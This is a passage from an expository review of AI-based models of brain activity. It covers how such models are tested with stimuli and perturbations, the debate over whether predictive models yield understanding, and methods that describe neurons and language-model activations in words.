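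Controversial stimuli can make experiments much more efficient. If two models disagree about one natural image in a hundred, only about ten of a thousand trials with natural images can distinguish them, whereas every trial with controversial stimuli can.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tried this in 2020 with handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. The networks that best predicted people's judgements had learned what images of each category look like. Networks trained only to assign labels did worse, and no model predicted the judgements perfectly. The method only ranks the models that researchers choose to test, and all of them may be wrong.

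The method suits the encoding models that Lima and colleagues compared. Two of them predicted responses in mouse V1 almost equally well but differed in how easily a probe could read orientation from them. An image on which their predictions diverged could show which model is closer to the mouse. But the method works only if some stimulus makes the models disagree. Networks 1 and 2 can agree on every stimulus, in which case only a change to one of their units will distinguish them.

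### Simulated experiments on human brain scans

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes it as a digital twin that lets researchers "test theories without requiring human subjects". The model takes the internal activity of pretrained AI models for video, audio and text, combines it in a transformer, and predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the cortex.

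d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, collected 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people. The figure needs some explanation, because they trained the main model on only 25 of these people, who provided 452 hours. They used the other 695 to test how well it generalised. For people who had watched films in a high-resolution scanner, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the median for one person's own scan. A single scan contains noise and personal differences, so a model can estimate the average better than most individuals do.

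The researchers then repeated classic experiments on the model. They gave it flashed pictures from several categories and compared the predicted responses with those of real participants. The model predicted the strongest responses to faces, places, bodies and written words in the areas known for each. Comparing its predictions for speech and other sounds also identified the main language areas, and it predicted that sentences would activate the left hemisphere more strongly than lists of words. The researchers also compared emotional with physical pain, and complex with simple sentences.

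This is generalisation, since the training data came mostly from films and stories and the tests used short, artificial trials. But neuroscientists already knew all these results. The agreement shows that the model can reproduce known findings, and is weaker evidence of how reliable it is when nobody knows the answer.

An independent audit found that some of TRIBE v2's predictions are badly wrong. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested the model for three well-established features of the sensory cortex that Meta's team had not examined. One is the map of the visual field. In people, a pattern on the left of the screen activates V1 in the right hemisphere, and a pattern on the right activates V1 in the left hemisphere. In TRIBE v2, the difference between the two sides was 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically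 indistinguishable from zero. Strawa also ran the analysis on an artificial model with the map built in and got a difference of 2.73, which shows that the method can detect such a map.

Strawa had predicted this failure from the model's design. TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture before predicting brain activity. If a feature has the value 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the average is 0.5, and swapping the sides doesn't change it. The model also failed to reproduce the map of sound frequencies in the auditory cortex. This is harder to explain because its audio features aren't averaged in this way. Strawa suggests that the cause may be training mostly on speech and film sound.

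Motion gave the opposite result. Strawa compared moving dots with still ones and took the 1 per cent of the cortex with the strongest preference for motion. Of these points, 22 per cent lay in the area known for processing motion, which covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex. The location is right, but the share fell to 11 per cent when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos. This drop is odd because a silent soundtrack should make no difference to a person watching dots.

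Strawa concludes that TRIBE v2 suits questions about what a stimulus contains, but not where it appears. Someone who didn't already know about the visual map could easily have mistaken its absence in the model for a discovery about the brain. Researchers therefore need to know what a model discards before they use it in place of participants. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model behaviour.

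### Changing a region inside a model

In all the experiments with TRIBE v2, the researchers changed only the stimulus. Adeli (2026) changes the predicted brain activity itself in *Noema*, a transformer trained on high-resolution fMRI from people looking at images. The same network predicts activity from an image, infers image content from activity, and fills in missing activity from the rest. A researcher can give Noema an image, alter the activity it predicts for one region, and see how its predictions for the other regions change.

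Adeli compared these changes with recordings of people who had viewed each image several times. The image stays the same across viewings, so differences between the recordings come from other sources, such as attention or scanner noise. If activity in two regions tends to rise and fall together across viewings, altering one region in the model should change the other. Adeli altered Noema and ridge regression, a simple linear method, in the same way, and Noema matched the measured correlations better.

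But nobody stimulated a brain, and correlations between regions can't show what stimulation would do. Two unconnected regions could both follow alertness, just as the two neurons both follow running speed. A model that predicted that raising activity in one region would raise it in the other would score well on the check but be wrong about stimulation. Adeli's check effectively measures how well Noema infers one region's activity from another's, which is similar to the filling-in it learned during training.

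Adeli proposes using Noema to screen hypotheses about interactions between regions, which is reasonable as long as an experiment follows. A direct test would be to stimulate one region during a scan and check whether Noema predicts the responses in other regions better than the measured correlations alone do.

### Why passive recordings leave the effect of stimulation open

García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why this kind of test is necessary. They describe a simulated system whose state x can settle at either of two levels. In a simple version, x changes at the rate

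dx/dt = −x³ + x + bu + noise

where u is the stimulation and b is how strongly the system responds to it. Without stimulation, x stays near −1 or +1, apart from occasional jumps caused by the noise. The term bu is then zero whatever b is, so recordings of the undisturbed system contain no information about b.

Yet b determines the effect of stimulation. Ignoring the noise, a system resting at −1 moves to +1 only if bu exceeds about 0.385 for long enough. With u = 0.5, a system with b = 1 crosses over because bu is 0.5, while a system with b = 0.5 shifts a little and returns when the stimulation stops. If these were two patients, a model trained on their resting activity could predict that activity perfectly and still have no basis for predicting which of them the treatment would help, unless sensitivity to stimulation correlated with some feature of resting activity.

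García Alanis and colleagues used such systems to test whether pretraining on stimulated activity helps. They trained one network on 60 undisturbed systems and another on 60 stimulated ones, then adapted each to 20 new systems by fitting three numbers per system. With only two to five measurements from a new system, the network trained on stimulated systems predicted its responses better. This advantage came mainly from training on the effects of inputs, and much less from training on the rarely visited states between the two levels. With more measurements, a simple equation of the right form, fitted from scratch, did as well.

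The researchers made the simulated task easier for the networks by giving them the exact rate of change at each point, without measurement noise. The simulation shows what kind of data a model needs, but not that the method would work on brain recordings.

### Tests on real and simulated neurons

Few studies have tested whether a model fitted to recordings can predict the effects of interventions that were absent from its training data. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest such test. In optogenetics, experimenters give chosen cells a light-sensitive protein and switch them on with light. To silence a whole area, they can shine light on its inhibitory neurons, which suppress the area's other neurons.

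Sourmpis and colleagues first simulated two circuits, each with two areas of 250 neurons. In circuit 1, area A sent signals to area B but received none back, while in circuit 2 signals went both ways. The researchers adjusted the circuits so that their undisturbed activity was almost identical. In both, a stimulus activated the two areas together on about half the trials, which counted as hits, and left them quiet on the others.

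They then fitted two types of recurrent network to the spikes, with one model neuron for each simulated neuron. The first was a generic network common in neuroscience, in which any neuron can excite some neurons and inhibit others. The second had biological constraints. Its neurons fired spikes, each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory (Dale's law), and inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. Neither type received information about whether B projects back to A.

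After fitting the models, the researchers stimulated area B in the circuits and, without further training, in the models, and compared the activity in area A. The table gives the distance between model and circuit, where lower is better.

| Model | Circuit 1, undisturbed | Circuit 1, light on B | Circuit 2, undisturbed | Circuit 2, light on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic network | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
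| Constrained network | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, with long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The generic network fitted undisturbed activity best but did far worse than the constrained one under stimulation. When the researchers silenced area B, the generic network predicted that every trial would become a hit, although the true hit rate barely changed. Averaged over all conditions, its error in predicting the change in hit rate was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. Some of the distances in the table are imprecise (the 1.15, for example, has a margin of error of 1.07), but the overall difference between the two types of network is statistically clear.

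The constraints probably help because of how the experiment silences an area, which is by using light to excite the area's inhibitory neurons. In the generic network, the corresponding units can excite other units, including some in area A, because training on undisturbed activity does little to prevent it. Switching them on can then activate the area that should have stayed quiet. Dale's law and local inhibition prevent this. Spikes mattered less, since the version without them did better on circuit 1 and worse on circuit 2.

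The simulated circuits were networks of spiking excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which favours a model built from the same kinds of neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues also found the same reversal in recordings from mice, which is therefore the more important result. The mice had to respond on some trials and hold back on others. The generic network again matched unseen ordinary trials better, while the constrained network did better on trials in which light had silenced part of the cortex.

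Sourmpis and colleagues also suggest using such models to design interventions on neurons, much as researchers use digital twins to design images. They compute how a small change in each neuron's activity would affect the animal's movement, then stimulate the few dozen neurons with the largest predicted effect. So far they have shown this only in simulation.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) tested whether a model could also predict changes in behaviour. The researchers added simulated electrodes to an image-recognition network whose units have positions on a model of the cortical surface. A simulated current changes the activity of nearby units, with less effect at greater distances, as in real tissue. The researchers then stimulated the visual cortex of two monkeys with small currents while the animals judged images. Across stimulation sites, the predicted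 and measured shifts in the monkeys' choices had a correlation of 0.53. The model therefore accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation between sites, which is much better than chance but far from precise control.

Other groups have fitted models to stimulation data. In 2024 Wagenmaker and colleagues used patterned light to stimulate chosen groups of neurons in mouse motor cortex, and predicted the population's responses with a linear model. Using the model to choose which neurons to stimulate next halved the data needed in some cases. Because the training data included stimulation, the study shows that a model can learn the effects of interventions from examples, but not whether it could infer them from undisturbed activity.

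None of these is a foundation model pretrained on recordings from many animals. No published study appears to have tested POYO, NDT3, POCO or the model of Wang and colleagues on held-out optogenetic, electrical or lesion data. It is therefore unknown whether they would pass this part of the fourth test, and the mouse result gives no reason to infer that they would from their accuracy on ordinary recordings.

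### Models built from wiring diagrams

Another approach starts from anatomy. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of the fruit fly's motion pathways, using the measured connections among 64 types of cell. The wiring diagram doesn't show how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong its synapses are, so the researchers estimated those values by training the network to detect motion in videos. They didn't fit it to any recorded activity, but its units responded much like the corresponding neurons had in 26 earlier studies.

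Unlike most of the brain-recording models described so far, this one has units that correspond to particular cells and synapses, so a researcher can delete a cell type from it and predict what the remaining cells will do. However, its agreement with the 26 studies concerns responses to visual stimuli, which doesn't by itself test predictions about deletions.

In 2024, Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain and tested the simulation's predictions about interventions. They modeled more than 125,000 neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the type of neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted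 which neurons would trigger feeding movements when activated, and the team confirmed predictions of this kind by activating neurons with light.

This is the strongest success described here on the fourth test, and the model wasn't trained on recordings of activity. But the model is highly simplified. Its neurons all follow the same simple rule and are silent until the researcher activates some of them, and it leaves out hormones and the fly's internal state. It can predict which neurons a signal will reach, but it can't forecast the ongoing activity of a particular fly, the way POCO does for zebrafish. The model of Lappalainen and colleagues has a different limitation, because it depends on a correct guess about what the circuit is for. Motion detection was a safe guess for the fly's visual system, but nobody could guess as confidently for most of the mammalian cortex.

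In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (2026), Xiao-Jing Wang proposes extending this approach to mammals, with the prefrontal cortex at the centre. The model would combine measured connections between brain areas with several cell types, and researchers would train it on many cognitive tasks. Each area in the model would be built to represent a specific brain area, so researchers would not have to search for the best match afterwards. The anatomy would be coarse, because the available data for monkeys give the strength of connections between whole areas, not the synapses between individual neurons.

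Such a model doesn't exist yet. Xiao-Jing Wang describes an early version, which performs one memory task, as "a baby step". But a smaller network that he built with Yue Liu shows the kind of prediction such a model could make. The network sorts cards by colour or shape and has to work out for itself when the rule has changed. Its activity has a different pattern under each rule. When Wang and Liu switched off SST cells, one of the network's three types of inhibitory cell, the two patterns became more alike and the network's accuracy fell to chance. An experimenter could check both effects by silencing the same type of cell in an animal that has learned to switch between rules.

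## Whether a model too large to grasp can explain anything

Nobody can follow a network with 350 million parameters the way a person can follow what goes wrong in Wang and Liu's card-sorting network when it loses its SST cells. The fifth test is whether a model provides an account that someone can reason with, and neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that fails this test lacks anything important.

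### Understanding as compression

One way to define understanding is as compression. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a good theory condenses a great many observations into something much shorter, and people can run it in their heads because it is so compact. The essay's example is the model of the spike that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. In this model, the voltage V across a neuron's membrane obeys

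C dV/dt = I − gₙₐ m³h (V − Eₙₐ) − gₖ n⁴ (V − Eₖ) − gₗ (V − Eₗ)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage towards which that current pulls the membrane, about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 millivolts for potassium. The neuron rests near −65 millivolts. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the gates in the channels are open. All three respond to the voltage, m within a fraction of a millisecond and h and n over several milliseconds.

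Those different speeds produce the spike. A small rise in voltage opens the m gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further, which opens more gates. A moment later the h gates shut the sodium channels, the n gates open the potassium channels, and the voltage falls again. Someone who knows this can work out other consequences without solving the equations. Slower potassium gates would make the spike last longer. A second stimulus immediately after the first would fail to trigger another spike, because the sodium channels would still be shut and the potassium channels still open.

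Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, uses a similar criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Brevity alone doesn't make a theory intelligible. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) fits on one line, but an error of one part in a million in the starting value typically makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps, so nobody can predict the fiftieth value without exact calculation.

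Understanding is also different from having a true model. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations give a good understanding of spikes, even though they treat the gate that shuts a sodium channel as independent of the gates that open it, which later experiments showed is wrong. A simulation could also be right about every ion channel in a circuit while adding little to its builders' understanding. In 2015 the theorists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli argued that if running such a simulation were the only way to predict an animal's behaviour, nobody would want to say they understood how the brain produced it.

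### Why accurate prediction may not be enough

Serre and Pavlick start from the fact that a false model can predict well. Ptolemy's astronomy described each planet as moving on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose center moved along a larger circle, and astronomers used it to predict the planets' positions for over a thousand years. With enough circles, the method can approximate any smooth repeating path, because adding up circular motions of different sizes and speeds amounts to a Fourier series. A good fit therefore does little to explain why planets follow the paths they do rather than others.

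Better prediction helped astronomers reject Ptolemy's false theory, though only after they had much better observations. The essay on compression in The Transmitter says that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy's model. But Kepler came between them, and his planetary tables of 1627, based on ellipses, were far more accurate than tables based on epicycles.

Serre and Pavlick next argue that current models can score well by using shortcuts. Besides the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law, they discuss Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices and a description of the task, and it predicts new participants' choices better than classical cognitive models do. Critics found that it sometimes stays accurate without the task description, by relying on regularities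 in the sequence of choices. If people repeat their last choice 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80 per cent of the time, whatever they are choosing between. Researchers can control for this problem, as they can with smooth calcium signals.

Even if a network contains the right mechanism, until somebody identifies it, neuroscientists have replaced one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. A control can't easily resolve this problem, but Serre and Pavlick don't think it has to be permanent. They point out that in some language models, adding one fixed vector to the internal activity turns the word "good" into its opposite, and adding another turns it into Spanish. If human concepts are organised similarly, simple additions and subtractions of brain activity should recover relations between meanings, and experimenters can test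 this. So a network can suggest a hypothesis about the brain even if the network works differently from the brain.

Chirimuuta, a philosopher of science, goes further and argues that models that predict better tend to provide less understanding. The main example is decoding arm movements from the motor cortex. An early method from 1986, the population vector, represents each neuron by an arrow pointing in its preferred direction. It scales each arrow by how far the neuron's firing is above or below average, then adds up the arrows. The method assumes that firing varies with the cosine of the angle between the movement and the preferred direction, and that the neurons' preferences cover all directions evenly.

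Neuroscientists now believe that both assumptions are false. If twice as many neurons preferred left or right as preferred up or down, the method would decode a movement at 45 degrees as one at about 27 degrees. But anyone who knows the rule can see that decoded movements will lean towards the more common directions, and the brain compensates for this bias during live control. Later decoders, including a recurrent network from 2012, are more accurate, but their users can't easily foresee what they will do. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding often comes from idealised models that are not literally true, which philosophers call a non-factive account. Chirimuuta also defends this account in a Brain Inspired podcast interview, *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020).

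The decoders show only that the most accurate model at one time was harder to understand than an older one. This doesn't establish a general trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, because a simple model could still be equally accurate. Hodgkin and Huxley's model was both accurate and easy to reason with. The population vector is easy to understand as a decoder, but its assumptions about the cortex are wrong, so it is debatable how much it helps anyone understand the motor cortex.

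### A map as detailed as its territory

The April 2026 essay in The Transmitter compares the large models to a map in a Jorge Luis Borges story. The map is as large as the empire it depicts and matches it point for point, and nobody has any use for it. The essay also gives the example of explaining to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms and legs, which is possible because Newton's laws are short. It is unclear whether the features inside a brain-recording model can be summarized as briefly.

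Current models are in some ways worse than Borges's map, which was as large as the territory it showed but included every detail. The visual cortex model of Wang and colleagues is also far too large to grasp, yet it contains no connections between the neurons it predicts. However, researchers can study a network in ways they can't study a brain. They can record every unit, repeat an experiment exactly, and show it a million pictures overnight. A model too large to grasp could therefore still help them build a smaller one.

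### Learning about the brain from a model nobody understands

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, object that Chirimuuta's argument conflates understanding a model with understanding the brain. They accept that an accurate model may be harder to understand than a simple one, but argue that it may still help neuroscientists reach their goal of understanding the brain. In their view, people grasp a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or say how one could.

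The bipartite invariance that Ding, Tran and colleagues found in mouse V1 fits this view well. It can be described in one sentence (a fixed pattern in one part of the visual field, any crop of a texture in the other), which a person can use to guess which pictures will excite such a neuron. The researchers did not have to understand the network's weights to find it, but they did analyse the model's predictions and test the result on mice. The case is therefore evidence against a general trade-off, but it is compatible with Serre and Pavlick's claim that prediction alone is insufficient.

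Crook and Kästner also distinguish two reasons why a trained network is opaque. The first is that its designers never wrote down a solution, because training found one. The second is that the solution may be very complicated. Later analysis can in principle supply the missing explanation, but it can't make a complicated solution simple. Chirimuuta had already answered this point, arguing that even if scientists wrote out a trained network's equations, the equations would be nonlinear and have too many terms to be as intelligible as the older models.

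Much then depends on whether the cortex has a short description. Ölveczky (2026), in *What to do when traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work*, recalls early work on how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both systems, he could trace signals from one group of neurons to the next and break a complicated computation down into simple steps. Researchers have not been able to explain many complex behaviours this way, and he suggests that explaining them may require a new concept of understanding. If the cortex has no short description, a faithful model of it would fail the fifth test. But repeated failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because neuroscientists have only recently begun to record thousands of cortical neurons at once.

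The philosopher Zoe Drayson makes a related point about truth in The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, which discusses a later book by Chirimuuta. Responding to the argument that the brain is too complex and irregular for simplified models to be true of it, Drayson says that someone who believes science describes the world as it is can accept a very convoluted theory, as long as it provides knowledge of that world. This supports the claim that large models could be true, but it doesn't make them easier to understand.

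Neuroscientists may not have to settle what "understanding" means. *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (Kording, 2026) recommends quietism, which in philosophy generally means declining to take sides in certain philosophical disputes. That seems sensible here, because two researchers can disagree about the word and still agree on whether a model predicts the effect of silencing an area, or whether anyone can foresee the model's behaviour without running it. Quietism about those narrower questions would be a mistake, because experiments can answer them.

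Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, takes a similarly practical view. Toneva acknowledges that nobody built pretrained AI models to explain the brain, and proposes treating them as biologists treat fruit flies, as organisms that researchers can perturb and gradually change. One method adjusts a language model so that its internal activity better matches brain recordings from people doing a natural task. A fruit fly is not an explanation either, but people have learned a great deal from studying fruit flies. The analogy is limited because flies and humans inherited many of their mechanisms from a common ancestor, while language models and brains have no shared ancestry.

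### Whether an explanation needs a body

Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the value of these models in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires modelling the body. Meanwhile, several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the idea that brain models, like language models, will keep improving with more data.

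The body matters because it is part of the loop that produces neural activity. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that models should include three features of animals' intelligence: feedback, biomechanics and modularity. A simple calculation shows how leaving out feedback can mislead. Suppose that a limb is at distance x from its target, and that a neuron's activity u corrects half of the error at each step:

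u = −0.5x,  x → x + u

If the limb starts at x = 1, the error goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, and the neuron's activity goes −0.5, −0.25, −0.125. A model trained only on the neuron would learn the rule u → 0.5u and predict its activity perfectly. The neuron has no memory, and only the limb's position persists from one step to the next, but the rule would make it seem that the neuron has a memory that fades by half at each step. If an experimenter held the limb still at x = 1, the neuron's activity would stay at −0.5, while the model would predict that it fades.

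One reply is that a large enough model could learn the effects of the body from data. According to the April essay in The Transmitter, this is possible in principle but doubtful in practice. The data would have to cover everything that shapes the link between brain and movement, perhaps including the animal's whole life history. Some researchers have therefore begun building models of the full loop between brain, body and world.

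How much of the body a model needs to include probably depends on the question. A few measurements of the body, as in the visual cortex model, may be enough for a mouse with its head fixed in front of a screen. But neurons in the motor cortex both control the limb and receive signals from it, so leaving out the body could easily produce the wrong mechanism. Simulating muscles in detail would not make a model easier to understand, though. The explanation in the example above takes two short equations, but one of them has to describe the limb.

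### Control without understanding

A model that explains nothing may still be useful. The April essay suggests that neurotechnologies could use such models to choose which neurons to stimulate to move the brain's activity away from a diseased state. The essay on compression compares public funding for the arts and science. The US National Endowment for the Arts receives around $200 million a year, while the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together receive more than $50 billion. The beauty of understanding is not why taxpayers give science so much more, so if predictions alone lead to treatments, the public will probably accept them.

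Medicine has many examples of control without understanding. Surgeons began to use ether in the 1840s, long before anyone had a good account of how anaesthetics work. But control requires predictions that stay true under intervention, and a model can be excellent at passive prediction without providing them. Even for images, where digital twins do best, *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) reports that models that appeared to predict the primate visual cortex equally well differed when researchers used them to synthesise images that control neural firing precisely.

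Users of an opaque model also have trouble knowing when to distrust it. Strawa needed to know how TRIBE v2 averages its video features to predict that it would lack a map of the visual field. A user without that knowledge would have had to discover the failure by experiment. Understanding a model therefore matters most when its errors are harmful and slow to appear. A user whose cursor drifts sees the error at once and can recalibrate, but if stimulation meant to prevent a rare seizure fails, the first sign might be a seizure.

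Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a large current attempt to model the brain through prediction from human recordings. The project has ten planned research campaigns, each adding one domain of mental function to a single model. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers record their brain activity with a powerful 7-tesla MRI scanner and with sensors that detect the weak magnetic fields from neurons. The project aims to deepen understanding of the brain and to guide treatment of individual patients.

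Data collection will take five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about the project's feasibility and usefulness. In the published design, the scanner shows where activity occurs and the magnetic sensors show when, but the team makes the two recordings one after the other. It therefore can't match a momentary lapse of attention in one recording with its effect in the other. Neither method records individual neurons, so the model could describe the activity of brain regions correctly without showing how the circuits within them work.

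Past forecasts give some reason for both patience and doubt. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviewed a 2014 essay collection in which the planners of big neuroscience projects described what they expected. He concludes that projects to build tools succeeded, sometimes by showing that a capability was worth having even when the proposed method failed, but that turning results into treatments remained hard. A large human dataset could similarly be valuable even if the first model trained on it fails.

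### Smaller models of single neurons

Large models can explain something only if somebody extracts a shorter account from them. One approach is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) used a model of macaque V4 built this way. Researchers first adapted an image-recognition network to recordings from three monkeys, producing a large "teacher". They then trained a compact "student" to reproduce the teacher's predicted responses to a large collection of further images. The teacher can provide as many examples as the student needs, which an experiment cannot do because a monkey can view only a limited number of images. Finally, the researchers adjusted the student on the real recordings.

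In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), Benjamin Cowley and colleagues looked for explanations by compressing a large model. They built a network with about 60 million parameters that predicted the responses of V4 neurons, then compressed it into separate models of individual neurons, which had roughly 12,000 parameters each and comparable accuracy. The compact models had similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how they combined the filters' outputs. For one model neuron that responded to dots, the team worked out how combining these outputs produced this preference, and proposed a circuit that experimenters could look for.

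This result is the best answer so far to the claim that a model must become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate. The large network was necessary for training but not for the final predictions, so most of its 60 million parameters were irrelevant to any one neuron. The result is also consistent with the minimodel study of mouse V1, which found that networks with only two convolutional layers predicted responses well.

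Still, 12,000 parameters are too many to hold in mind, and Hodgkin and Huxley's model had a few dozen at most. Further analysis has produced a short account of a dot detector, but it is uncertain how many V4 neurons can be explained as briefly. Compression also does not improve identifiability, as networks 1 and 2 show. A student learns to match its teacher's outputs, so its layers need not correspond to the stages between the eye and V4. The circuit for dots is valuable because experimenters can test it, but until they do, it explains only the model and remains a hypothesis about V4.

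### Describing neurons in words

A neuron's behaviour can be described even more briefly, in a sentence. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, produced verbal descriptions for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, a digital twin predicted the response to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. The AI model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each selected photograph, then used the captions to summarise what each set had in common, such as a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye. Neurons that are almost silent at rest can't show much suppression, so for those the team described only what excites them.

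To test a description, Lad and colleagues had a language model turn it into several prompts and an image generator draw new pictures from them. A program then rotated, resized and shifted each picture to get the strongest or weakest response. The same twin that had chosen the original photographs predicted these responses. The table shows how often the response to a neuron's best generated picture fell in the extreme 5 or 1 per cent of its predicted responses to natural photographs, and how often this happened with random photographs adjusted in the same way.

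| Neurons and aim | Extreme 5%: described | Extreme 5%: random | Extreme 1%: described | Extreme 1%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, excite | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppress | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons in the twin, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much. Each score for described pictures is for the best of several. If the control had used the better of two random photographs, it would have reached the top 5 per cent for almost 10 per cent of neurons without rotation or resizing. The control's reported figures for excitation are lower, so it apparently wasn't scored on the best of several. A fairer control would narrow the gap but not close it. The best of 20 random photographs, without rotation or resizing,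 would reach the top 1 per cent for about 18 per cent of neurons, far below the 84 per cent for described pictures.

The threshold is also generous. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, but each description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the same tail of the distribution is easier than matching the original pictures.

In V1, the program that rotates the pictures supplies some of the information that the descriptions should contain. Orientation is the most important property of many V1 neurons, but a description that mentions only fine parallel lines can still pass, because the program can find the right angle by trying many. Lad and colleagues introduced this step because the AI models were unreliable at specifying a feature's position, size and angle.

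The researchers regard the V1 results as a check on the method, since it recovered the known preferences for edges and stripes, they say, without any prior knowledge of neuroscience. That claim is doubtful, because Gemini was almost certainly trained on many accounts of V1 and was instructed to summarise properties such as orientation and scale. The descriptions also revealed no new kinds of preference in either area, as the researchers say. Success would be more impressive in a part of the brain where nobody knows what to expect.

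Verbal descriptions also lose some of the relations between neurons. Lad and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of V4 neurons responded, then compared these similarities with those between the pictures each neuron responded to most strongly, and between captions of those pictures. The correlation was 0.52 for the pictures and 0.36 for the captions. The team also generated new pictures from the descriptions and passed them through the twin. The similarities between the resulting responses correlated with the original similarities at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1.

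The larger problem is that the evidence for each description and the test of it both came from the twin. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, its top pictures for that neuron will contain eyes, the description will mention them, and the twin will then predict that pictures of eyes excite the neuron. The test therefore shows only that the descriptions fit the model. Images designed on a digital twin did excite real neurons in earlier experiments, so many of the descriptions probably also apply to the monkeys, but nobody has shown these generated pictures to the animals.

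A sentence that has passed such a test would still describe only what a neuron prefers, and many different circuits could produce the same preference. It would satisfy part of the fifth test, though, because a person could use it to predict responses without running the network. Researchers could measure this by giving people the description, asking them to rank ordinary photographs by how strongly the neuron will respond, and comparing their rankings with recordings from the monkey. Ordinary photographs matter here because extreme pictures make up a tiny fraction of what an animal sees, and a description that works only for those would leave most of the neuron's activity unexplained.

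## Interpreters trained on the activations of AI models

The AI model that described neurons in macaque visual cortex worked from captions of the pictures that excited them, not from the neurons' activity. Researchers who study AI models have trained language models to take another network's internal activity as input and describe it in words.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to their values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The activation that most interpreters take as input is its value at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in the brain because both are hard to decode. Activations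 are easy to collect, but nobody knows everything an activation contains, so there are no correct descriptions to train interpreters on. Interpreters differ mainly in how their designers make up for this lack.

### Training a model to answer questions

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. They obtained known answers by planting them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains. Researchers give the target model an instruction that produces a known property, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They pair the activations with a question about the property and the correct answer. A commercial language model writes the instructions, questions and answers. A second language model, the interpreter, then receives the activations and the question, and training adjusts it to produce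 the answer. The loss is the usual one for language models:

loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, question, activations)

where aₜ is token t of the correct answer. The loss is low when the interpreter gives the correct answer a high probability.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these training examples. The activations come from a conversation in which the user asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is by presenting such paradoxes.

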